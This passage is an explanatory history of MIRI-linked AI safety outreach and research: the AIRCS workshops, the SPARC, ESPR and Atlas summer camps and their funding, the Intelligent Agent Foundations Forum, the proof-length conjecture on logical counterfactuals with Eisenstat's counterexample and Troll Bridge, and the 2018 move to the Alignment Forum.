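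These rates could be wrong in either direction. They are per seat, and many guests came back, so the rate per person must be higher. If a third of the 180 to 240 seats went to returning guests, the eight jobs came from 120 to 160 people, a rate of 5–7%. As CFAR pointed out, some effects also take years to show. Anyone who attended in mid-2019 had little time to change jobs by December.

The workshops had no comparison group. Shlegeris chose guests partly because they looked good enough for MIRI to hire, and some were already working on AI safety, so a number of them would have found such jobs anyway. CFAR admitted that neither it nor the participants could say with much confidence what would have happened without the workshops.

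MIRI usually recruited from the workshops, but it also sent existing job applicants to them. If it had hired Arthur, he would have counted as an AIRCS graduate who joined MIRI, even though the workshop was the last stage of his job application. A Facebook post had prompted him to apply, and he had passed a quiz, two interviews and a paid test before he arrived. It is unclear how many of the six hires had applied before attending, but they are weaker evidence for the workshops than they seem.

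Salamon objected to judging the program mainly by career changes. She saw its main purpose as helping people think more clearly about AI risk, whatever they did next. The program may have done this, but nobody measured whether it did.

The program took a lot of time as well as money. Together with the summer fellows program, it made up about half of CFAR's workshops in 2018 and 2019. MIRI did not publish what it spent on the workshops alone. One reviewer of AI safety charities thought such workshops were very valuable for bringing in technically talented people, and considered the lack of such people one of the field's main shortages. Even one extra researcher for every three workshops might justify the expense if that person did important work. Whether MIRI's own recruits met that condition depended on the new research.

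### How it ended

The research was already going more slowly than MIRI had hoped. In late 2018 Soares wrote that nobody involved expected it to die soon. In December 2019 he reported steady progress and fewer confusions each week. His hypothetical example of an encouraging finding was that three apparently unrelated problems all called for the same branch of mathematics. He was disappointed to have spent so much time on the basic framework but expected more exciting results reasonably soon.

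The pandemic halted the workshops in early 2020, before most of the ten planned for that year could take place. MIRI's leaders gave up on the new research that December. According to MIRI, some of the staff who stayed tried to rescue it and others moved to new experiments. Soares didn't know whether the research had failed, despite the larger team, because of how MIRI had carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

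The workshops never resumed, and Salamon gave the clearest explanation in October 2021. She wrote that MIRI had paid the workshops' direct costs and lent them researchers because it had specific projects to hire for. MIRI had since discontinued those projects, and she thought this, not the pandemic, was the main reason there had been no workshops since vaccines became available. She was interested in running similar events if other groups would help pay for them or provide researchers.

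MIRI left its workshop page online, with a 2023 notice that it is not actively planning more workshops but may run some in the future.

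## Summer programs for mathematically gifted teenagers

MIRI and CFAR's workshops for programmers were aimed at people who might change jobs within months, but some of the same organisers also taught high school students. In August 2012 they started the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), a free camp in California for mathematically talented teenagers. A European version followed in 2016, and both still run. Several instructors at these camps are well known in AI alignment. There is much less evidence that their students entered the field, and almost none that any students took up agent foundations.

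### SPARC

According to Davey (2018), in *Teaching Today's AI Students To Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders*, SPARC was founded by Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Andrew Critch, Anna Salamon and Yan Zhang, a mathematician who still directs it. CFAR was its legal and financial sponsor. The first camp ran for a week at UC Berkeley and was open to anyone from students about to start high school to those who had just finished. The founder of Art of Problem Solving, a company that trains students for mathematics contests, announced the camp on the company's blog.

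By 2018 SPARC was inviting 30 to 35 students each summer for two weeks. Most had won prizes at mathematics or computing olympiads, though Zhang also had good results with a few strong writers. In 2015 the camp cost only about $90,000 to run, and all the main organisers except Salamon were volunteers.

Zhang thought olympiad winners would usually gain little from more mathematics, so he looked for what else would help them most. He chose skills such as socialising and arguing productively, and taught them partly through improvised games. In 2017 the organisers made half the classes optional, and students still filled them. According to CFAR, popular sessions in 2019 included "statistical street fighting", double crux and a class on negative emotions. Chen, who attended twice as a student and once as a counselor, credits the camp in *Things SPARC* with about a quarter of the life skills he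 regularly uses.

AI took up little of SPARC's timetable but was an important part of its purpose. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute gave SPARC a three-year grant of about $30,000 a year. The proposal promised to emphasize AI and to present AI safety research as a primary option when students discussed careers. In 2016 and 2017 combined, SPARC held just over ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and threats to humanity's survival. Steinhardt taught machine learning, and Christiano taught a class called "Irresponsible Futurism". A former student wrote in *SPARC Applications Are Now Live!* that people around CFAR had started the camp to interest mathematics students in AI alignment and effective altruism, and that it had since broadened.

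### The European camps

In 2016 CFAR ran a pilot called EuroSPARC, an eight-day camp planned for about 20 students and 10 instructors. It became the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR), which met in Britain in 2017 and 2018. In 2019 Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took over as director. That year ESPR also separated from CFAR and moved its operations to the Czech Republic. Its team, now called FABRIC, also runs the more technical Program on AI and Reasoning (PAIR).

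Davey described ESPR as "explicitly focused on AI risk", but ESPR's *FAQ* lists a broader range of subjects: information theory, cryptography, communication, game theory, judgment under uncertainty and AI. One class, on Bayes' theorem, starts with how a perfectly rational agent would respond to new information and then turns to practical uses such as medical tests. Suppose 10 of 1,000 people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy people. Then 9 people with the disease test positive, but so do about 89 of the 990 healthy people, so someone who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of being ill.

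This is probably as close as the camps usually come to agent foundations. It introduces the idea of an ideal reasoner, but not the problems that arise when the reasoner is part of the world it reasons about. ESPR reports that alumni tend to value the other participants and the atmosphere more than the classes.

### Atlas and the camps running in 2026

The Atlas Fellowship was a much more expensive program for students aged 13 to 19. In 2022 it brought 111 fellows from 18 countries to 11-day programs and at first offered each a scholarship of up to $50,000. Its application included the logic puzzle that Keys had used to test CFAR's participants, rewritten to be about genes instead of marriages.

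In the EA Forum post *Atlas Fellowship*, a former SPARC student whom Atlas had rejected put the full cost at $80,000 to $90,000 per fellow and asked why Atlas needed such large awards when SPARC and ESPR attracted talented students without them. Fellows replied that the money let them take gap years or avoid debt. One cited a poll of 50 to 60 fellows in which 36 said a full scholarship would help their careers or reduce their loans, while seven said their parents were already paying for everything. Another reader pointed out that fellows had a reason to answer yes if they thought it might lead to more money.

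Atlas later cut the award to $10,000, then closed. The Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023) gives three reasons: funding had become harder to find, the program had achieved less than its co-founder hoped, and staff thought they could do more good by working directly on AI safety.

The older camps outlasted it. SPARC's *Supplementing Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition 2026* reports that the camp has run every year since 2012 and costs $100,000 to $150,000, or roughly $3,300 to $5,000 per student. FABRIC recruited for ESPR and PAIR in 2025 and 2026. The SPARC dates below come from Borderless' directory entry *SPARC*, and the others come from FABRIC.

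| Program | Students | Latest plans |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | Mainly high school students | 22 July–1 August 2026, California State University, East Bay |
| ESPR | Ages 16–19 | 26 July–5 August 2026, Somerset, England |
| PAIR | Ages 16–21 | 22 August–1 September 2026, Somerset, England |
| Atlas | Ages 13–19 | Closed in November 2023 |

### What the funder wanted

Open Philanthropy was the camps' most important funder for years. The table draws on its grant pages, as well as Longterm Wiki's *European Summer Program on Rationality — General Support* for 2019 and Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)* for August 2022.

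| Date | Program | Amount | Main purpose or hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | SPARC | $304,000 | Greater awareness of effective altruism and the risks of AI |
| July 2016 | EuroSPARC | $120,000, within a larger grant to CFAR | A European pilot |
| May 2017 | ESPR | $340,000 | Directing students towards problems the funder considered important |
| January 2018 | SPARC | $560,000 | Greater awareness of effective altruism |
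| July 2019 | ESPR | $510,000 | General support after leaving CFAR |
| 2022 | ESPR | $4,715,000 | General support, including a London residency for alumni |
| August 2022 | SPARC | $700,000 | Projects related to effective altruism and longtermism, which gives priority to the long-term future |
| August 2024 | SPARC | $180,000 | Exit grant |

These grants total about $7.4 million, more than three-quarters of which went to the European camps. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* attributes the first grant mainly to the quality of the instructors and students. The money would help pay for a logistics manager, so Christiano, Steinhardt and the others could spend more time on other work. Open Philanthropy's main reservation was that the manager would report to CFAR, whose management it doubted.

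Open Philanthropy's *SPARC — General Support* describes the 2024 payment as an exit grant. SPARC has since relied on about $120,000 from quantitative trading firms, though it does not want them to be its only sponsors. One reason to diversify is that these firms compete with research for the same students. A grant from Carina Initiatives now funds FABRIC.

### Did the students go into alignment?

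The teachers are easier to trace than the students. Christiano and Critch both became known for AI safety research, and Kulveit leads an alignment research group in Prague. The closest link to agent foundations is Mihály Bárász, lead author of the paper on programs that cooperate by proof, whom PAIR lists as its director from 2024 to 2026. But Bárász had done that work years before he ran a camp, and most of the others were already interested in AI safety, so their involvement shows only that the camps could attract such people as teachers.

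Evidence about what students went on to do is mostly anecdotal. In 2018 Davey cited a company making spreadsheets for finance and a shared house for programmers as examples of what alumni had done. In 2019 two of SPARC's instructors were former students. Shlegeris (2020) wrote in *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* that "a decent number" of SPARC and ESPR alumni had gone on to work directly on the causes effective altruists consider most important. He gave no figure and acknowledged that it was hard to know what the camps had caused. One commenter was less enthusiastic about teaching high schoolers but said that data from SPARC, which they had not seen, might change their mind.

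SPARC has taught about 30 students a year since 2012, which comes to roughly 450 people, and FABRIC counts almost 400 alumni. FABRIC says some of its alumni do AI research, while others compose music, found companies or write science fiction. Neither organisation appears to have published how many of its alumni entered AI safety, and neither names a former student who works on agent foundations.

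The closest thing to an independent check on the camps' influence is a 2020 Open Philanthropy survey of about 200 people, most of them doing or interested in work on the long-term future. Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that respondents first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at an average age of 20, and only 9% at 16 or younger, so the camps were probably not the usual way in. Rose names CFAR among the stronger influences but credits its adult workshops and the programs it ran with MIRI. Rose does not single out SPARC or ESPR, though Open Philanthropy did not publish the full ranking.

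This is only weak evidence against the camps. Someone who attended the first SPARC at 16 was 24 at the time of the survey, and someone who attended ESPR at 16 in 2017 was 19. Rose also surveyed mainly people whom Open Philanthropy or its advisers already knew, which would tend to leave out anyone still at university.

Time alone would not show whether a camp made a difference, because students who win olympiads are likely to do well with or without one. Suppose that 2% of such students would go into AI safety anyway, and that a camp doubled this to 4%, a large effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would have to follow about 1,100 students who attended and as many similar students who did not. At 30 students a year, SPARC would take more than 35 years to enroll the first group.

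### Drawing teenagers towards a cause

Shlegeris favored more outreach to high schoolers. He roughly calculated that if work done a year later is worth 10% less, recruiting someone four years younger is worth 0.9⁴, or 66%, as much. Recruiting the younger person would then break even if it were about a third cheaper, which he thought plausible. He expected younger people to be easier to persuade, partly because they demand less knowledge from recruiters.

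The main ethical objection is that people who are easier to persuade are also easier to mislead, and a recruiter who benefits from this has a conflict of interest. One commenter said that good students often try hard to please authority figures, so they may endorse ideas enthusiastically without holding them strongly. Others objected to Shlegeris's talk of "converting" young people, or warned that parents might be angry if a child changed career plans or gave away money.

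Shlegeris also worried that teenagers who joined the rationality community might feel cut off from ordinary society and do worse in college admissions. They might stop doing mathematics for fun because AI safety seemed more important, and become worse thinkers as a result. He thought younger people might also be more vulnerable to the disorientation Salamon had seen in adults who took AI risk seriously.

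He wrote only one line about the risk of abuse at residential programs. A commenter replied that this was not enough, because ESPR had failed to protect students from someone who later faced credible accusations of serious abuse. The commenter cited CFAR's own account of the case and called it "a terrible track record for this sort of outreach effort".

The organisers respond to the worry about persuasion by saying they introduce ideas without pressing them. Zhang told Davey that SPARC's staff often discussed effective altruism with students but did not press them to adopt it. One member of the camps' staff said the staff had repeatedly discussed how much effective altruism to include explicitly and had mostly settled on "fairly little". Optional classes also make it easier for students to avoid a subject.

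These safeguards are reasonable, but they do not remove the tension with the funder's aims. Open Philanthropy supported SPARC partly in the hope that students would become interested in effective altruism. It said so on its website, but a parent choosing a mathematics camp might never look there. Many summer camps promote a religion or a cause, and this is easier to defend when families know about it before they apply.

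ESPR tells parents that its staff meet all minors at the airport and that some are trained in first aid and crisis intervention. It accepts nobody under 16, though it attributes this to the venue's restrictions. The FAQ does not cover how ESPR vets or supervises the adults at the camp, which is closer to the commenter's concern.

One former student who first went to ESPR at 17 found it extremely valuable but knew others who had been unhappy, more often with the rationality side than with effective altruism. According to Rose, respondents to Open Philanthropy's survey thought on average that 16 would have been the best age for them to hear about these ideas, and only five wished they had heard later. But the survey mainly reached people who had stayed involved, so it would have missed most of those whom an early introduction had put off or harmed.

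## The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum

MIRI's workshops and summer programs lasted days or weeks, and the people who met there needed somewhere to continue the discussion. From 2015 to 2018 they mainly used the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (IAFF). Anyone could read it, but only members could post freely. This rule kept the standard of the mathematics high but made the forum hard for newcomers to join.

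### From an email list to a public site

Before 2015 much of this discussion took place in a closed email group on decision theory, and some of it on LessWrong. According to LaVictoire's *Welcome, new contributors!*, many of the forum's early users came from one or the other. LessWrong was open to outsiders but covered far too many topics. One reason given for the new site in the comments on *New forum for MIRI research*, its announcement on LessWrong, was that academics whom MIRI sent to LessWrong wondered why people there were also discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter. MIRI wanted a site with a narrower focus that new contributors could find and join on their own.

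Benja Fallenstein, Alice Monday and Elliott Jin wrote the forum's code. The software was basic but could display mathematical notation. MIRI put the code online so that others could improve it. Researchers used the forum privately for several months before MIRI opened it to the public on 18 March 2015. MIRI's announcement listed eight posts already on the forum, three by Fallenstein and one each by Vladimir Slepnev, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Paul Christiano, Soares and LaVictoire. Within four days, Fallenstein, LaVictoire and Jessica Taylor had posted guides to recent work on three topics, including how to build an AI that accepts correction.

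MIRI modeled the forum partly on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians where users earn privileges as others vote for their contributions. MathOverflow's founders, David Zureick-Brown and Anton Geraschenko, advised MIRI. Their site had shown that a public forum could host discussions professionals found worth their time if it was strictly moderated.

### What people could discuss

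A few days before the launch, MIRI circulated a draft of the rules among the existing members. It sorted subjects roughly as follows.

| Status | Subjects |
|---|---|
| On topic | The problems in the technical agenda |
| Usually on topic | The mathematics of agents that modify themselves, abstract properties of goals, workable models of the agenda's problems |
| Off topic unless connected to the subjects above | Recent advances in AI, mathematical logic, philosophy of mind, threats to humanity's survival, effective altruism, human rationality |

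The welcome post at first also excluded "anything that cannot (yet) be usefully formalized or modeled mathematically". A LessWrong reader objected that researchers have to work through informal examples before they know what to formalise, and that the rule might encourage "cargo cult formalization", meaning mathematical notation used for show. LaVictoire changed the wording to exclude "non-technical philosophizing" instead. This was a sensible change, since one of the forum's best discussions began two months later with a conjecture that its author had deliberately left informal.

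The rule against general AI research caused a longer argument. One reader was astonished that a forum about safe AI would treat artificial intelligence and machine learning as off topic, and called it an "anti-rationalist ivory tower". The reader said that companies' recommendation systems were probably showing whisky advertisements to alcoholics, and thought that building a recommender that respected its makers' values would help people immediately and teach theorists more than designs that assume unlimited computing power.

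A MIRI researcher who was also taking a master's degree in AI answered that the rule was narrower than it looked. A small working example of a system learning values would be welcome, as would a reasoned argument that deep learning could or could not learn human values, but a report on how well deep learning did on standard tasks would not. The researcher also thought that a safe design was easier to find for an imaginary computer with no resource limits, and that people should do that before trying to scale the design down.

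The critic expected human-level AI within 10 to 15 years and asked whether MIRI would have practical results by then. The researcher thought this timescale fairly unlikely. Progress since 2015 has been much closer to the critic's forecast and has come from the machine learning methods that the forum left to others. A forum that covered all of machine learning would have lost its focus, but the critic was right that people working on practical safety had few places to talk.

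### How a newcomer became a member

Members joined by invitation, but outsiders could work their way in. Suppose a graduate student who knows nobody at MIRI has written about decision theory on her own blog. Under the rules that MIRI announced in 2015:

1. She signs in with a Facebook account and posts a link to her article. Only she and the members can see it.
2. One member reads it and clicks Like. Members can now reply to her, but the public still sees nothing.
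3. A second member Likes it, and the link and the replies become public.
4. After she has posted a few good pieces of her own work, the administrators make her a member. She can then write posts on the forum itself and Like other people's contributions.

Comments by outsiders also needed two Likes. To reduce spam, MIRI required a Facebook account to sign in, and it meant to add other sign-in methods when it had time.

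Under this system, visitors to the forum saw only work by members or work that at least two members had approved. Members could also question a newcomer about an article before the public could see it.

The forum's entry rules disadvantaged people outside MIRI's circle. People without a Facebook account could not take part, and those without a blog or similar page had to set one up first. Most of the early members came from the email group, LessWrong or MIRI's own staff, so someone with an unfamiliar approach needed two people from this small circle to like it. Beginners were probably affected most. No member could point out an interesting mistake in an article until a member had Liked it, so the beginners who most needed an explanation were likely to get no response.

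### What the members produced

MIRI's researchers and collaborators wrote 139 posts on the forum in 2015, or between two and three a week, which is high for a field with so few full-time researchers. MIRI did not report how many newcomers earned membership through links, so it is hard to tell how much the forum widened the field.

Much of the work on the forum came from MIRI's paid research associates. Benson-Tilsen posted results on which kinds of self-reflection a reasoner can do. Stuart Armstrong posted ideas for keeping AI systems under control, and Garrabrant posted on logical uncertainty and decision theory. MIRI's interns tidied up older results, some of which appeared on the forum.

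Vanessa Kosoy used the forum to develop a separate theory of logical uncertainty, based on what Kosoy called optimal estimators. An estimator here is a fast program that guesses the answers to questions it has no time to work out. It is optimal if no other fast program has a noticeably smaller average squared error. For example, if the answer is yes to 30% of a set of questions, and no fast program can tell which ones, the best guess for each question is 0.3, even though each has a definite answer. Guessing 0.3 every time gives an average squared error of 0.21, while guessing 0.5 gives 0.25. MIRI's review of 2015 described this as a large body of work that Kosoy had not yet formally published, though much of it was already on the forum.

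### A conjecture about the length of proofs

The forum worked best when members posted ideas that might be wrong. The clearest example began at MIRI's decision theory workshop of 4–6 May 2015, where Garrabrant proposed a way to make sense of logical counterfactuals.

In the $5 and $10 example above, the agent never takes the $10. In logic, the statements "if it takes the $10, it gets $10" and "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" are therefore both true, and both can be proved given enough time. To compare its options, an agent needs a way to tell that only the first describes what would have happened.

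Garrabrant's idea was to compare how hard it is to prove "if φ, then ψ" and "if φ, then not ψ", where φ and ψ are statements. If the shortest proof of the first is much shorter than the shortest proof of the second, the conjecture is that ψ is what would really have followed from φ. This is plausible because a short proof usually traces the consequences of φ directly, while a proof of the opposite usually has to show that φ is false, which takes longer.

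Garrabrant gave an example from computer science. 3SAT is the problem of finding on/off settings for many switches that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches. A fairly short proof shows that a fast method for 3SAT would provide a fast method for every problem whose answers are quick to check, which computer scientists write as P = NP. This holds whether or not P really equals NP. To prove the opposite, that P would not equal NP if 3SAT had a fast method, someone would presumably have to show that 3SAT has no fast method, which nobody had managed.

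Garrabrant deliberately left "much shorter", "proof" and "what would really have followed" undefined. A technical definition of "much shorter" would have made it impossible to refute the conjecture with a single example, so he suggested that readers take it to mean half as long. People at the workshop tried and failed to find a counterexample, and started calling the conjecture the "trolljecture". Garrabrant published it on the forum on 15 May, nine days after the workshop ended.

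### Eisenstat's counterexample

Sam Eisenstat soon replied in the comments with a counterexample found the day before. Fallenstein thought one step needed a stronger assumption about arithmetic than Eisenstat had made, and gave an example where the step clearly worked. Eisenstat filled the gap with a short argument. LaVictoire and Fallenstein encouraged Eisenstat to write up the counterexample, and the result was *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, which uses a simpler agent.

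The agent chooses between two actions. Action 2 always gives a payoff of 5. Action 1 gives 10 if Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, is consistent, and 0 if it is not. The agent searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that action 1 gives 10. If there is one, it takes action 1, and otherwise action 2.

Mathematicians believe that arithmetic is consistent, so action 1 would have paid 10. However, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The agent never finds the proof it needs, takes action 2 and gets 5. Meanwhile there is a proof that action 1 would have paid 0:

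1. Suppose that the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0. Then arithmetic is consistent, because otherwise action 1 pays 0.
2. The agent takes action 1 only if there is a proof that it pays 10. So arithmetic proves that action 1 pays 10. By retracing the agent's search, it also proves that the agent takes action 1.
3. A consistent system that proves both of these things cannot also prove that action 1 pays 0. In other words, arithmetic cannot disprove the supposition in step 1.
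4. If arithmetic cannot disprove the supposition, adding it to the axioms creates no contradiction. So the enlarged system has just proved its own consistency, which Gödel showed only an inconsistent system can do.
5. The supposition therefore contradicts arithmetic. If the agent takes action 1, it gets 0.

Arithmetic has no proof at all that action 1 would pay something other than 0, so by Garrabrant's conjecture, action 1 would have paid 0. The conjecture also implies that arithmetic would have been inconsistent if the agent had taken action 1, as though the agent's choice could affect whether arithmetic is consistent.

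Without a limit on how long the agent searches, only one of the two proofs exists, so comparing them might seem unfair. Eisenstat therefore limited the search. Arithmetic can then also prove that action 1 yields 10, by running the agent and finding that it takes action 2. But that proof must be longer than the agent's limit, since otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1. The misleading proof barely grows as the limit increases, so it is still much shorter.

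Eisenstat traced the mistake to step 2, which reasons backwards from the action to its cause. This is valid logic, but people do not use it to work out what would have happened. If someone pushes a barometer's needle to "storm" by hand, the weather does not change, even though a needle there normally signals bad weather. The theory of causation handles this precisely by cutting the link between the thing someone changes and its usual causes. Eisenstat concluded that nobody yet had a good equivalent for logic.

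### The revised version

At a later MIRI workshop, LaVictoire, Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell found a way to rescue the idea. LaVictoire explained it on the forum in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*. Instead of choosing between two conclusions outright, it gives each a score between 0 and 1. The score for ψ is

(length of the shortest proof of "not ψ") ÷ (combined length of the shortest proofs of ψ and of "not ψ").

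If the proof of ψ takes 100 lines and the proof of "not ψ" takes 9,900, ψ scores 0.99. The score is useful only when the starting assumptions contradict one another, because otherwise they could not prove both ψ and "not ψ". The score therefore suits logical counterfactuals, which always start from a false assumption.

LaVictoire's main change was to add the consistency of arithmetic to the assumptions. In Eisenstat's example, where one also assumes that the agent takes action 1, the proof that it gets 10 is very short because it only needs the rule for action 1. The proof that it gets 0 has to include a proof of Gödel's theorem. The score for 10 is therefore close to 1, which is the right answer.

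LaVictoire was not very confident in the revised conjecture, but hoped that a counterexample would at least be enlightening. Eisenstat found one for this version too, and LaVictoire added a notice to the top of the post. Eisenstat later said the counterexample wasn't deep, because it is easy to make up statements that are hard to evaluate, and proof length then gives odd results.

One reader was unconvinced and found the revised conjecture's answer in the new example intuitively correct. The reader thought that without some reasoning backwards, an agent could not take account of other programs whose choices depend on the same mathematical facts. The dispute was hard to settle because the conjecture was informal. A counterexample showed only that the conjecture disagreed with people's intuitions about what would have happened, and those intuitions could differ.

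### What the quick refutations achieved

By the time MIRI reviewed its 2015 work, it had rejected definitions of counterfactuals based on proof length, though its researchers still gave them some thought. Without the forum, a few people from the workshop might have pursued the idea for much longer, and someone elsewhere might later have had the same idea without knowing why it failed.

The exchange also encouraged related work. That July, Garrabrant's *An Approach to Logical Counterfactuals Inspired by the Demski Prior* used probabilities to try to keep the spirit of the conjecture. The method draws statements at random, favoring simple ones, and accepts each one that does not conflict with φ and the statements already accepted. Statements that follow from φ by a short proof will usually be accepted. A workshop participant tested proof-based counterfactuals against the standard axioms for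 causal reasoning and described the results on a personal blog, in *Provability counterfactuals vs three* (2015). The forum's link system was meant to bring in outside work of this kind.

Garrabrant had also looked for a way to rule out many theories at once. In *Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds*, he compared two popular approaches. One picks the best world in which φ is true, according to some ranking of worlds. The other traces the effects of φ through a network of causes with no loops. He proved that the two are equivalent and that both fail if a certain kind of cycle exists, but he left open whether one does. The simplest such cycle would be two statements that each follow counterfactually from the other but lead to different worlds.

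The counterexample has outlasted the conjecture. In *Troll Bridge*, Abram Demski retells it as a story that he thinks Benson-Tilsen invented. A traveler wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the traveler crosses for a dumb reason, such as faulty logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up −10, and staying off the bridge 0. By much the same argument as before, an agent that decides by proof becomes certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, so it stays off.

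Demski shows that agents that weigh probabilities also fail by refusing to cross. Refusing might seem reasonable for an agent that acts only on proofs, because it cannot prove that its own logic is sound. But an agent that is 99% sure of its logic ought to value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10, or 9.8. Instead it finds the proof that the bridge would blow up, becomes certain of this, and values crossing at −10. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point. An agent based on logical induction might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, then find the proof and never cross again.

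Demski blames "playing chicken with the universe", the rule described above that makes an agent do whatever it proves it will not do. The rule prevents one kind of bad proof but allows this other kind. Some readers thought the agent's reasoning was sane, and one asked whether anything similar could happen in an ordinary setting such as chess. Demski agreed that such cases were probably rare and said they were not among his main worries. He uses the problem mainly to test theories of counterfactuals, and many of them fail the test. A later post, *Counterfactual Induction*, still uses the original idea in a variant of logical induction, where proof length determines what would happen in impossible worlds.

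### Problems by 2018

*Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, written by the team that built the forum's replacement, explained that IAFF had become difficult to maintain, made it hard for new researchers to join in, and covered too little.

Upkeep was a problem from the beginning. MIRI had built its own software. Fallenstein, one of the three people who wrote it, was also one of MIRI's very few researchers, and time spent on the site took away from the mathematics. Already in 2015, MIRI was asking members which features would be worth the work.

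Besides the membership rules, new researchers faced posts written for people who already knew the background. Demski wrote *Troll Bridge* because the problem had been circulating for years without a good introduction. Eisenstat's original post was abstract and did not mention a troll or a bridge, so people who had heard of the problem by name could not find it by searching.

The forum's narrow scope was the main reason it became obsolete. In 2015 most people doing technical work on long-term AI safety could fit their research under MIRI's agenda or close to it. By 2018 MIRI had a second agenda on machine learning, and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were publishing safety work on their own blogs, mainly on a subject that the forum's rules discouraged. MIRI had also begun keeping most of its new results private, which presumably left its staff with less to post. The new site's team therefore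 arranged with MIRI to import the old posts, redirect their addresses and close IAFF, according to MIRI's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018).

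## The move to the Alignment Forum

In 2018 the LessWrong team replaced IAFF with the Alignment Forum, which accepted every kind of alignment research and copied all its posts to LessWrong. Agent foundations gained readers and newcomers this way, but it now shared a site with machine learning research, which soon grew much faster.

### Building the new site

Oliver Habryka, Ben Pace, Raymond Arnold and Jim Babcock built the Alignment Forum on LessWrong's code after several months of talks with the people who ran IAFF. The EA Forum's entry dates the beta to 10 July 2018 and the official launch to 29 October. The developers thanked the following supporters for making the site possible: the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that helps research groups working on extreme risks; EA Grants, a small-grants scheme within effective altruism; and Nick Beckstead, Matt Wage and Eric Rogstad.

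Arnold explained the wider scope in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*. He described agent foundations as "one particular paradigm" and thought that researchers in different paradigms should communicate with each other. At the launch, the team estimated that the whole field had 50 to 100 people. Their work was spread across the OpenAI and DeepMind blogs, Paul Christiano's site, IAFF and LessWrong, none of which suited a conversation across the whole field.

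The beta opened on the same day as the summer fellows' writing day, so many visitors first saw a large number of posts by the fellows. The organisers had not expected so many, because the previous year's fellows had written roughly two posts. Several readers complained that they could not absorb so much at once.

At the launch, Habryka wrote on MIRI's blog that IAFF would close within weeks. The team moved the old posts and emailed IAFF's contributors about importing their work. The new forum shared its accounts with LessWrong, so any LessWrong user could log in, but only Alignment Forum members could post.

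The move at first made posting less convenient for mathematicians. On IAFF they could draft a post in an ordinary editor for LaTeX, the standard system for typesetting mathematics, and paste it in. One IAFF user found that the beta linked copied formulas to each other, so that editing one changed the other without warning. The user also pointed out that parts of these posts would end up in papers and needed to be easy to copy out. By the launch, the team had added a plain-text editor that accepted pasted LaTeX.

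### An outsider's route

Consider again the graduate student who writes about decision theory and knows nobody at MIRI. Under the rules of 2018:

1. She publishes her post on LessWrong, where anyone can read it, vote on it and reply immediately.
2. One of the forum's 50 to 100 members likes it and promotes it to the Alignment Forum.
3. She can now answer comments on her post there. She also starts to earn the forum's own karma, the points that readers award by voting, and can vote on other people's work there.
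4. If members often promote her work and vote for it, the software recommends her to the moderators as a possible member.
5. If the moderators invite her, she can post directly and promote other people's work.

This was much better for beginners than IAFF's system of Likes, because they could get an explanation of their mistakes on LessWrong even if no member noticed them. But becoming a member was probably harder. IAFF's administrators expected to admit people after a few good posts, while the Alignment Forum's team warned that membership would grow "rarely and slowly".

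Members' posts and comments on the forum also appeared automatically on LessWrong, where anyone could respond, but forum readers did not see those responses unless someone promoted them. The two sites kept separate scores, so a researcher could see what specialists thought of a post without the views of the larger crowd. If members' votes gave a post 12 points and other readers' votes gave it 30, LessWrong would show 42 with 12 in smaller type beside it, and the forum would show only the 12.

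Some LessWrong users disliked this. One replied to the beta announcement that they hated having "even more explicit status stratification" on the site, and asked the team to at least hide it from users without the special votes. Another had no interest in technical AI work and wanted a way to hide the forum's posts.

To keep the forum from belonging to one group, the team sought a moderator from each of MIRI, CHAI, DeepMind and OpenAI. The moderators would be able to invite members, and would know the researchers in their own organisations much better than the site's designers did.

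### What the first members wanted

The team surveyed the people it had invited to the beta and received 34 replies. It asked them to imagine a forum with one new post a day and rate how often they wanted to see each kind of post. A score of 1 meant once a year, 4 meant once every week or two, and 5 meant a third of all posts. *Welcome & FAQ!*, the team's updated 2021 guide to the forum, gives the averages.

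| Kind of post | Average score |
|---|---|
| Theory typical of MIRI or CHAI | 4.4 |
| Machine learning research typical of the safety teams at OpenAI or DeepMind | 4.2 |
| Informal discussion of research methods and assumptions | 4.1 |
| Clearer explanations of earlier research | 3.7 |
| Formal work on interesting topics with a doubtful link to alignment | 3.5 |
| Informal discussion of basic questions about advanced AI | 3.3 |
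| Typical forecasting of advanced AI | 2.2 |
| Interesting technical ideas unrelated to alignment | 2.2 |

Theory came first, but a lead of 0.2 among 34 people is small. The category also combined MIRI's work with CHAI's, which relied much less on logic, so its score does not show how many invitees wanted agent foundations in particular. The invitees clearly wanted both theory and machine learning, which supported the decision to widen the scope.

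Their tastes were a poor guide to what later became popular. Forecasting tied for last place, but in 2021 the team's three examples of top-voted posts included "Are we in an AI overhang?", a post about whether companies could suddenly afford to train far larger AI systems. The three also included "Embedded Agents", the opening post of *Embedded Agency*.

The invitees also rated whether the link with LessWrong would make them contribute more or less, on a scale from 0 to 6 where 3 meant it didn't matter. The median was 3, and only one person answered below 3. If all 34 answered, at least half must have chosen 3.

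Finally, the 34 predicted how much they would write, and their forecasts added up to 0.99 posts and 3.2 comments a day. By August 2021 the team counted about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, written by several hundred people, or roughly two posts and nine comments a day since the launch. At the rate they forecast, the original 34 would have written about 1,000 of the posts.

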